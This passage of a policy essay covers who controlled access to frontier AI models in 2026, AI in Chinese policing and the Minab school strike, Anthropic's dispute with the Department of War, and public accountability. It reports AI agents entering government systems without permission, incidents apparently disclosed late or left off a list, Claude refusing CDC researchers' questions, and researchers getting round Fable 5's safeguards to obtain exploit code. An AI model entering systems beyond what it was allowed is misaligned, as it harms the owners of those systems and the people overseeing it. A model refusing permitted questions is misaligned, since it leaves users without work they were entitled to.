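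Anthropic chose the partners itself, although it was talking to US officials. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

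This rule protects many people through a few organisations, but it disadvantages small hospitals and lone researchers. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so with access were therefore at most about one in a thousand of that group.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations without access had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. OpenAI was vetting security researchers before letting them use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. An AI company that approves one security company and not its rival may influence which of them wins customers.

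### A voluntary order

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on vetting models before release. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models are strong enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.

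The order does not authorise any compulsory licence. As is standard in executive orders, it also creates no enforceable right against the government, so a company that officials left off a list could not rely on the order in court.

The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer, and that nobody had yet written the criteria for choosing partners. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements. Ten days later the government used a compulsory power from a different area of law.

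### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls in this way.

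Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

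Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former head of security at Facebook, had seen an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the industry thought the directive had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

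On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. For the next five days, nobody could use Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Officials could defend this by pointing out that they knew who was using Mythos 5. They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government testers early access to its models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and compute for research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Customers, who took no part in the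 negotiations, got back a slightly less useful model.

Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If it had been able to check nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners, and the government would probably have faced fewer complaints at home. Better identity checks would help suppliers keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they would also make it easier for a government to withdraw a model from everyone outside its borders.

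### Approval customer by customer

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June but gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. AsiaOne reported that about 20 partners had access, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved them one by one. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited access at the government's request. It objected to this process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against hackers.

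Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to take its best models offline. Even without a threat from officials, OpenAI had reason to consider the consequences of refusing. In Pettit's terms, a credible threat is itself interference, but outsiders can find it hard to tell whether one exists, as in this case.

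The restriction on Sol seems to have been short. By mid-July the software developer Simon Willison was already crediting competition from Sol for a change in Anthropic's pricing. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for use instead, but from 20 July it included the model in its more expensive plans (Willison 2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*). If Willison is right, Anthropic's customers got better terms within weeks of the government allowing the sale of Sol.

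On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which companies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs with the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Three days later CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies got new models. An anonymous source said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners in their security programmes.

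A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate if companies submit their lists voluntarily and always follow the answer they get.

Written rules could have cleared this up. The administration completed its voluntary testing framework by early August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that trusted-partner status may be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and that nobody outside the administration knew how membership worked. A regional bank that wanted to join could not have found out whether it was eligible or how to improve its chances.

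### Britain's lost and restored access

Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In September, Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, the newest version, or explain why. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported on 25 September that the Trump administration had then asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

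AISI, the best-funded government body of its kind, had plenty of money and expertise, but it could not test a model without access to it. Once a company sells a model to the public, AISI can test it as a customer, although by then the model may already have exposed users to a dangerous flaw. AISI cannot do this with a model that never goes on general sale, such as Mythos 5.1.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had no formal way to challenge the decision. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about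 the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### Where access stands in December

Companies again make many of the decisions about who gets access. Google first released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to vetted cybersecurity experts, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. The release came a day after technology executives signed an accord at the White House pledging to police the risks of their own systems, according to an AFP report in The Standard. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, officials and six companies that had signed the accord set dates for some commitments. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aims to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

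Anthropic's customers can buy Fable 5.2 for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs the same, but only vetted organisations can use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 once partners had used up their free credits, so the price of Anthropic's restricted models has fallen by about two-thirds since April. Approval is now a bigger obstacle than price. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for three levels of access, a clearer route than lobbying.

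| Restriction | Who decided | Known rule | Who went without | How they could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Harm that an attack on the organisation could do | Everyone off the list | Ask Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Export controls, with no detailed reasons | All users, most of them for 19 days | Anthropic could negotiate |
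| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | No published criteria | All but about 20 customers | No known route |
| Partner lists, July to September | Disputed between CNBC's sources and the White House | Unpublished framework | Unknown | No known route |
| UK testing, September | Trump administration, by request | US review first | AISI | Ministers could lobby |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Vetting of security experts | The general public at first | No known route |
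| Mythos 5.2, December | Anthropic | Verification programmes | Organisations that do not qualify | Apply to Anthropic |

Those who could object had to persuade the same people who had made the decision, or officials of the same government. This favours those who already have influence. Anthropic recovered its models in under three weeks and Britain recovered its access in about the same time, but a small security company that failed to get onto a list had no minister to lobby for it.

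### A short precaution or a warning?

One reading of 2026 is that companies and officials took sensible precautions and the public waited briefly for access. The argument for limiting dangerous abilities to a few users applies to hacking while defenders need time to repair their systems. Glasswing's partners used that time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Everyone who uses the repaired software is safer.

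The delay also did most users little harm. If hacking ability doubles every 5.7 months, as Lyptus Research estimates, the newest models' ability would have grown only about 8% during the 19-day wait. People who lost Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8. The wait was much longer for a security team outside Glasswing, which may have had no way to apply for a Mythos model until August or October. The 182 days from 7 April to 6 October are slightly longer than one doubling period.

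The other reading is that revocable access is no basis for power. A business that had built a product on Fable 5 on Tuesday could lose access on Friday evening because of a report it had never seen. Anthropic could already withdraw access, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it can too, so customers now depend on the goodwill of both.

The harm a customer suffers when a provider withdraws a model depends on what the customer can use instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a security firm earns $10,000 a month more with the best closed model than with an open-weight one on its own machines, and that a sudden withdrawal would cost it $100,000 in missed contracts. The closed model is the better choice unless the chance of a withdrawal in any month is above 10%. If the firm can keep the open-weight model ready as a backup at almost no cost, and this limits the loss to $20,000,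 the closed model remains the better choice until that chance reaches 50%.

So revocable access can still be well worth having. But the calculation treats withdrawal as a chance event, like a power cut. A government or supplier can also choose when to withdraw a model and from whom. A newspaper that uses AI to investigate officials has more reason to worry about a 1% risk if those officials can influence the decision. Nothing in the events of 2026 shows that anyone targeted a user in this way, but the June directive shows that it could be done at short notice and without detailed reasons.

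The two readings are therefore about different criteria. Access improved for ordinary customers, who ended the year able to buy a better model than they could in April. Defenders' capacity also grew. Accountability improved much less, because neither the companies nor the government had to justify their choices to an independent body. The government gained power over the companies, while the companies kept most of their power over customers. It is harder to say whether this concentrated power further. Moving a decision from a private company to an elected government can make it more democratic, but here officials decided without a specific law or published criteria.

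### Restricted models are harder to check

While Fable 5 was offline, outsiders could test Anthropic's claim about the weaker models but not whether Fable 5 itself was more dangerous, so the public had to choose between the government's judgement and Anthropic's. Anthropic says that CAISI, part of the same Commerce Department that issued the directive, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

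During the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, only OpenAI, its outside testers, the government and approved customers could examine the model to check OpenAI's claim that it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. Customers who want to be approved for the next preview have a reason to keep their criticism quiet.

Releasing a model publicly so that researchers can check it would also give it to attackers. Giving it to independent testers avoids most of that risk, which is why Britain's loss of access mattered even though it was brief. The auditors in the December accord will help less if each company hires and pays its own, for the reason Karpf gave about evaluators inside AI companies.

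### Criteria, time limits and appeals

If the next restriction is a precaution, officials should be able to name the danger they have found, restore access once somebody has dealt with it, and defend the decision to an outsider. Rules requiring this would show which of the two readings is right and make the second less worrying.

Published criteria would let people compare a decision with its reasons. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon method is right, the method would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic should not be the only one writing a scale for judging its own products, but a government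 could adopt something similar.

The government has a reason to keep its hacking tests classified, since developers might train models to score just below the threshold. It could still publish the steps it follows and the kinds of organisation that qualify as trusted partners. This would also help protect officials from suspicion. Some of Trump's allies blamed Amodei for the alarm about AI and hacking, and Anthropic has had a separate dispute with the US defence department, so people can easily suspect that officials had motives besides security for the June directive.

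If directives lapsed after 14 days unless officials gave detailed written reasons for extending them, the burden of proof would shift to the government. The June directive would have expired on 26 June unless the Commerce Department had explained why the public should go without Fable 5 for five more days. The 30-day limit in the executive order does not shift the burden, because it covers only the government's early access to a model and companies may ignore it.

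Appeals have to go to someone other than the decision-maker, and they have to be quick, because within six months newer models would have replaced the one in dispute. Anthropic has asked for a process set out in law under which the government could block unsafe releases. Appeals against Anthropic's own decisions about who gets access should meet the same standard. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects such as Glasswing. That body could also hear complaints from organisations that a company had refused access.

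A US appeal process might not have helped AISI, since a foreign government may have no standing to use it. Britain would need a written agreement with the United States on when Washington may ask companies to withhold a model, and for how long.

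## Does AI let governments act with fewer people's consent?

Governments use AI as well as restricting it, and Ball and Hadshar fear that it will free rulers from needing other people's cooperation.

Soldiers can withhold cooperation by holding their fire or changing sides, and officials can do so by asking for an order in writing or leaking it. Informants, who tell rulers who opposes them, can report nothing or make things up. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig. The authorities had ample information from the Stasi, but local party officials called for dialogue, the police held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

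An agency with fewer staff also has fewer people who might expose wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of an agency's 1,000 employees strongly object to an order, and that each objector has a 10% chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one of the 20 objectors does so is 88%. If AI takes over the work of 900 employees and the remaining 100 object and talk to journalists at the same rates, there are only two objectors and the chance falls to 19%.

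AI can also strengthen courts, journalists and opposition groups, so the answer depends on whether it helps rulers faster than it helps the people who restrain them. The evidence comes from Chinese policing, an American war, and a dispute between the US government and one of its AI suppliers.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether AI helps an authoritarian government control unrest. From nearly three million Chinese government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they identified 28,023 that public security bodies, such as police forces, had awarded to makers of facial-recognition AI. One contract in Heilongjiang Province required a system that covered at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with a database of news reports, which recorded 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

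When unrest in a Chinese prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its public security bodies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. An economic slump might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect from the unrest that weather helped to explain. Thunder or rain affects whether people gather on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. The weather-based estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

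Police buy more AI where unrest is already common, so it was harder to measure whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in different prefectures. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI than average, weather that favoured unrest had about three-quarters of its usual effect. Where they also had more high-resolution cameras, it had about half its usual effect. More cameras alone made no difference.

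AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce unrest, so these places were probably not just better run. But the estimate is imprecise, and with some sets of controls it falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

Police forces that bought the AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This matters for refusal because a patrol officer who recognises a neighbour in a crowd can look away, while a desk officer who receives a list of matched names may never have met any of the people on it. However, lower hiring does not prove that the police force shrank, and Beraja and colleagues did not measure refusals.

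The companies gained too. Within two years of its first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm was three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other AI firms lost out. They think this could create a cycle in which repression funds innovation that makes further repression easier, but they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

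These systems recognised faces but could not read millions of messages or question a suspect, as current AI could. Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in the Nepali Times that AI may make closed political systems more stable than open ones, because control over data and the most advanced models is becoming more centralised. He offers no new measurements. He thinks decentralised open-source AI could prevent this outcome, and points to Taiwanese engineers who are building a civic model on DeepSeek, which comes from authoritarian China.

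### Maven and the school in Minab

The US armed forces used AI to choose targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes, combines more than 150 data sources to help staff select targets and coordinate attacks. On the first day, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. One was a primary school in Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

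Those figures come from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. A US intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore went into Maven as a military facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

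Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, though it is unclear why. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had also cut the units that assess risks to civilians by about 90%. Central Command's own team fell from ten people to one, and nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site.

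If checking a target for civilians takes an hour, ten people working 40 hours a week would need two and a half weeks to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need 25. AI that speeds up choosing targets but not checking them therefore makes the checks look like an obstacle. However, the officials could not say whether a civilian-risk review would have raised doubts about Minab.

AI's share of the blame is disputed. The officials listed overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence, rushed planning and staff cuts. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Hegseth's cuts and the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike could have led to the same mistake without Maven. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision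 and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

The Minab strike is some evidence that AI can leave people less time to notice a reason to object. Analysts, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in an attack, and any of them might have refused if they had known the target was a school. The strike is only weak evidence that AI lets leaders override people who object, because nobody is known to have objected.

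### Who has answered for the strike

The Trump administration at first blamed Iran. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). By 5 March an initial military inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Eight days later Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

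The Pentagon did not share its findings, and Democratic senators demanded them in July. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been almost complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), an article in the left-wing outlet Common Dreams, reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The report was still unpublished in late November.

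In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, and a White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes. In November Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, announced eight impeachment charges against Hegseth, one of them over weaker protection for civilians, according to *نماینده همحزب ترامپ*, a Persian-language report by Iran's Mehr News Agency that cited the Associated Press.

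Accountability, as Bovens defines it, has mostly failed so far. Congress and the UN have asked questions, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and no official is known to have faced consequences.

### Anthropic's refusal

Governments that rely on AI depend less on their staff and more on the companies that supply the AI. A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War tested whether a supplier can restrain a government by refusing its demands. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot about the risks of AI-driven power concentration.

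The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

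The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The department objected to a company setting limits at all. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's leaders had said that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A government has good reason not to want a supplier deciding by phone what the government may do in a war, and voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives.

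On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that an adversary might sabotage, or might use emergency powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth banned companies that do business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

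Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had used two laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2010 | A supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| Must the risk involve hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Finding | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department's exclusion of Anthropic was reasonable and constitutional |
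| What it left in place | The government's right to choose its suppliers | The department's ban on Anthropic's products in its supply chain |

The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The district court had found that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

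The appeals panel split two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to decline (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

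### How much a supplier's refusal is worth

Anthropic's limits were weak even before the dispute because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. An official who broke the terms would probably not have been caught unless someone inside the department spoke up, so the limits still depended on its staff.

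Suppliers are also easier to replace than they look. If several companies offer similar models, they all have to refuse in order to stop the government. If each of five suppliers independently had a 50% chance of refusing, at least one would agree 97% of the time. A law that bound all five would work better than relying on any one company to refuse.

Anthropic's refusal did have some effect. The department needed months to remove Claude, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. A large technical lead over rivals, which worries people like Cotra, also makes a supplier's refusal more effective. The lawsuit made public the government's entire justification for the bans,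 a four-page memorandum.

The appeals court's ruling creates a problem for Cotra's proposal that companies train models to obey the law instead of their owners, because such models would have to refuse illegal orders. The department argued that a model's refusal to cooperate during operations could lead to deaths, and the court found that concern reasonable. If officials can exclude a model because it might refuse, suppliers have a reason to train models that never refuse. A court might treat a model that refuses only clearly illegal orders differently, but this case did not settle that.

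There is little evidence yet that employees of AI companies have refused such work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief did not stop either company from selling AI to the government.

### Evidence that restraint can keep up

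New technology does not always strengthen the people in power, because others can use it against them. Beraja and colleagues note that researchers have found that social media has helped protest movements in many countries. After Minab, commercial satellite images and weapons analysis let outsiders challenge the official account. AI could make such work cheaper, much as Rosie does for checking Brazilian politicians' expenses. The rise in lawsuits by Americans without lawyers may be another example, although few of these plaintiffs win.

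AI can also speed up the checking of targets. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. This is useful, but the military controls both the targeting and the check, and the feature gives Congress and the courts no new way to find out what happened.

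Governments can be slow to adopt AI, which gives legislatures and courts time to respond. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance, and the department tests each new Claude model before using it in operations. But the Pentagon made Maven central to its operations in about a year, so the delay may be shortest in the government bodies that can do the most harm.

Large security forces also still need people. Chinese police forces that bought facial-recognition AI kept hiring officers, and humans made the decisions that led to the Minab strike. For now, AI has reduced the work at particular steps, especially watching crowds and choosing targets, but rulers still depend on their staff far more than in coup scenarios where a leader needs hardly anybody. However, staff are a weaker check on rulers if they have only a minute to approve an AI recommendation.

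### What would settle the question

The most useful data would be on the staffing of armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. Headcount alone is not enough, because a force can stay the same size while AI takes over decisions that people might have refused to make. Researchers would need to know how many people must approve an arrest or an air strike, how long each has to decide, and whether any of them can stop it. They could also repeat the Chinese study with newer AI that reads messages and predicts behaviour, and compare police forces that buy this AI with similar forces that do not.

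Refusals are harder to count because officials often refuse quietly and governments conceal other refusals. Resignations, transfers, disciplinary cases and formal objections would give a partial record. Refusals could fall because staff receive fewer bad orders, have less time to notice them, or are more afraid to refuse. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give officials realistic test cases that contain an illegal order or an obvious error, some with AI recommendations and some without, and measure how many they catch. They could run the same tests on the AI models.

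Oversight bodies would also need to report which AI tools they have and how many decisions they can examine. Suppose an inspector can review 100 of a ministry's 1,000 decisions a year. If AI lets the ministry make 10,000 decisions and the inspector review 200, the inspector's capacity doubles but the share of decisions reviewed falls from 10% to 2%. To restore the old share, the inspector would need tools to review 1,000 decisions a year, and access to the ministry's records of what its AI recommended and who approved it.

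## Can the public hold AI's owners and users to account?

Courts, inspectors and legislatures can keep restraining governments and AI companies only if the public backs them and notices when they fail. To do this, the public needs all four parts of democratic capacity: learning what is happening, deliberating, deciding, and seeing its decisions carried out. Events in 2026, mostly in the United States, tested each part.

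### Learning what AI systems have done

In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later OpenAI published a list of its incidents that omitted this one. OpenAI agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not notice these intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent lab.

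Görgen, a critic of the industry, calls this concealment. Poor monitoring may explain part of it, since employees had reportedly warned managers that the company was not watching new models closely enough during tests. Other companies have disclosed incidents themselves. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But nobody outside a company can tell how complete its list is.

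California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. "Critical" mostly means death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in at a website may not count. The public will get only an anonymised yearly summary of these incidents.

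AI companies are voluntarily disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though this may be partly because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

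Companies may soon have more say over what the public learns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, and Görgen reports that its tasks would include defining how companies report incidents.

### Deliberating with a machine as mediator

People who know what is happening still have to work out what they want done about it. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a conflict between giving everyone an equal say, including as many people as possible, and having people think the matter through. An election includes millions of people without making them discuss anything, while a citizens' assembly discusses a question at length but has few seats.

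Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to ease that conflict and tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through argument. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The machine revises it, and the members choose between the old and new versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

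The voting rule matters more than the drafting. Suppose that draft A calls for lowering the voting age to 16 at once, draft B for a trial in local elections, and draft C for no change. Two strong supporters rank the drafts A, B, C, one mild supporter ranks them B, A, C, and two opponents rank them C, B, A. A and C each get two first choices and B gets only one, but B wins because three of the five members prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. The machine therefore tends to select a statement that most members find acceptable over one that more members rank first.

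Participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to a human mediator's in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is only modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference, and the AI's greater advantage may be that it drafts in seconds what takes a person several minutes. Its effect on division was clearer. Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, found that AI mediation left groups less divided, while simply sharing opinions did not. Once members had criticised a draft, the AI also gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified.

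The same team repeated the experiment with a sample that matched the British population and got similar results. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), that assembly met online for three one-hour sessions and heard no expert evidence. A group can become less divided by converging on a mistake, which this design could not detect. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also attributes an objection of principle to a critic named Volpe, that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for statements people will endorse may work against the free argument he valued.

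### Larger trials since

Trials of automated moderation have been much larger. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform manages the queue to speak, prompts quiet participants and moves a video discussion through its agenda, but does not draft statements. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. A randomised trial in Finland compared meeting in person with a human moderator, meeting by video call with a human moderator, and using the platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, where participants had only audio, produced mostly similar results.

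Gelauff and colleagues write about a platform they helped to build, but the Finnish design is strong because it assigned people to formats at random. It shows that software can replace the moderator without changing the result, but not that software can bring in many more people, because taking part still requires their time. *Habermolt* (2026) makes this point about AI mediators, which can summarise thousands of opinions while each participant still has to read, write and come back. In six middle-income countries, *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* used the Stanford platform for discussions that took each person about ten hours. At that rate, 500 people would spend 5,000 hours and 50 million voters would spend 500 million hours.

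AI facilitation may also keep people away from public deliberations. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI facilitated, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An assembly on AI policy that used an AI moderator might therefore deter the people with the strongest objections to AI.

### Who has to act on the answer

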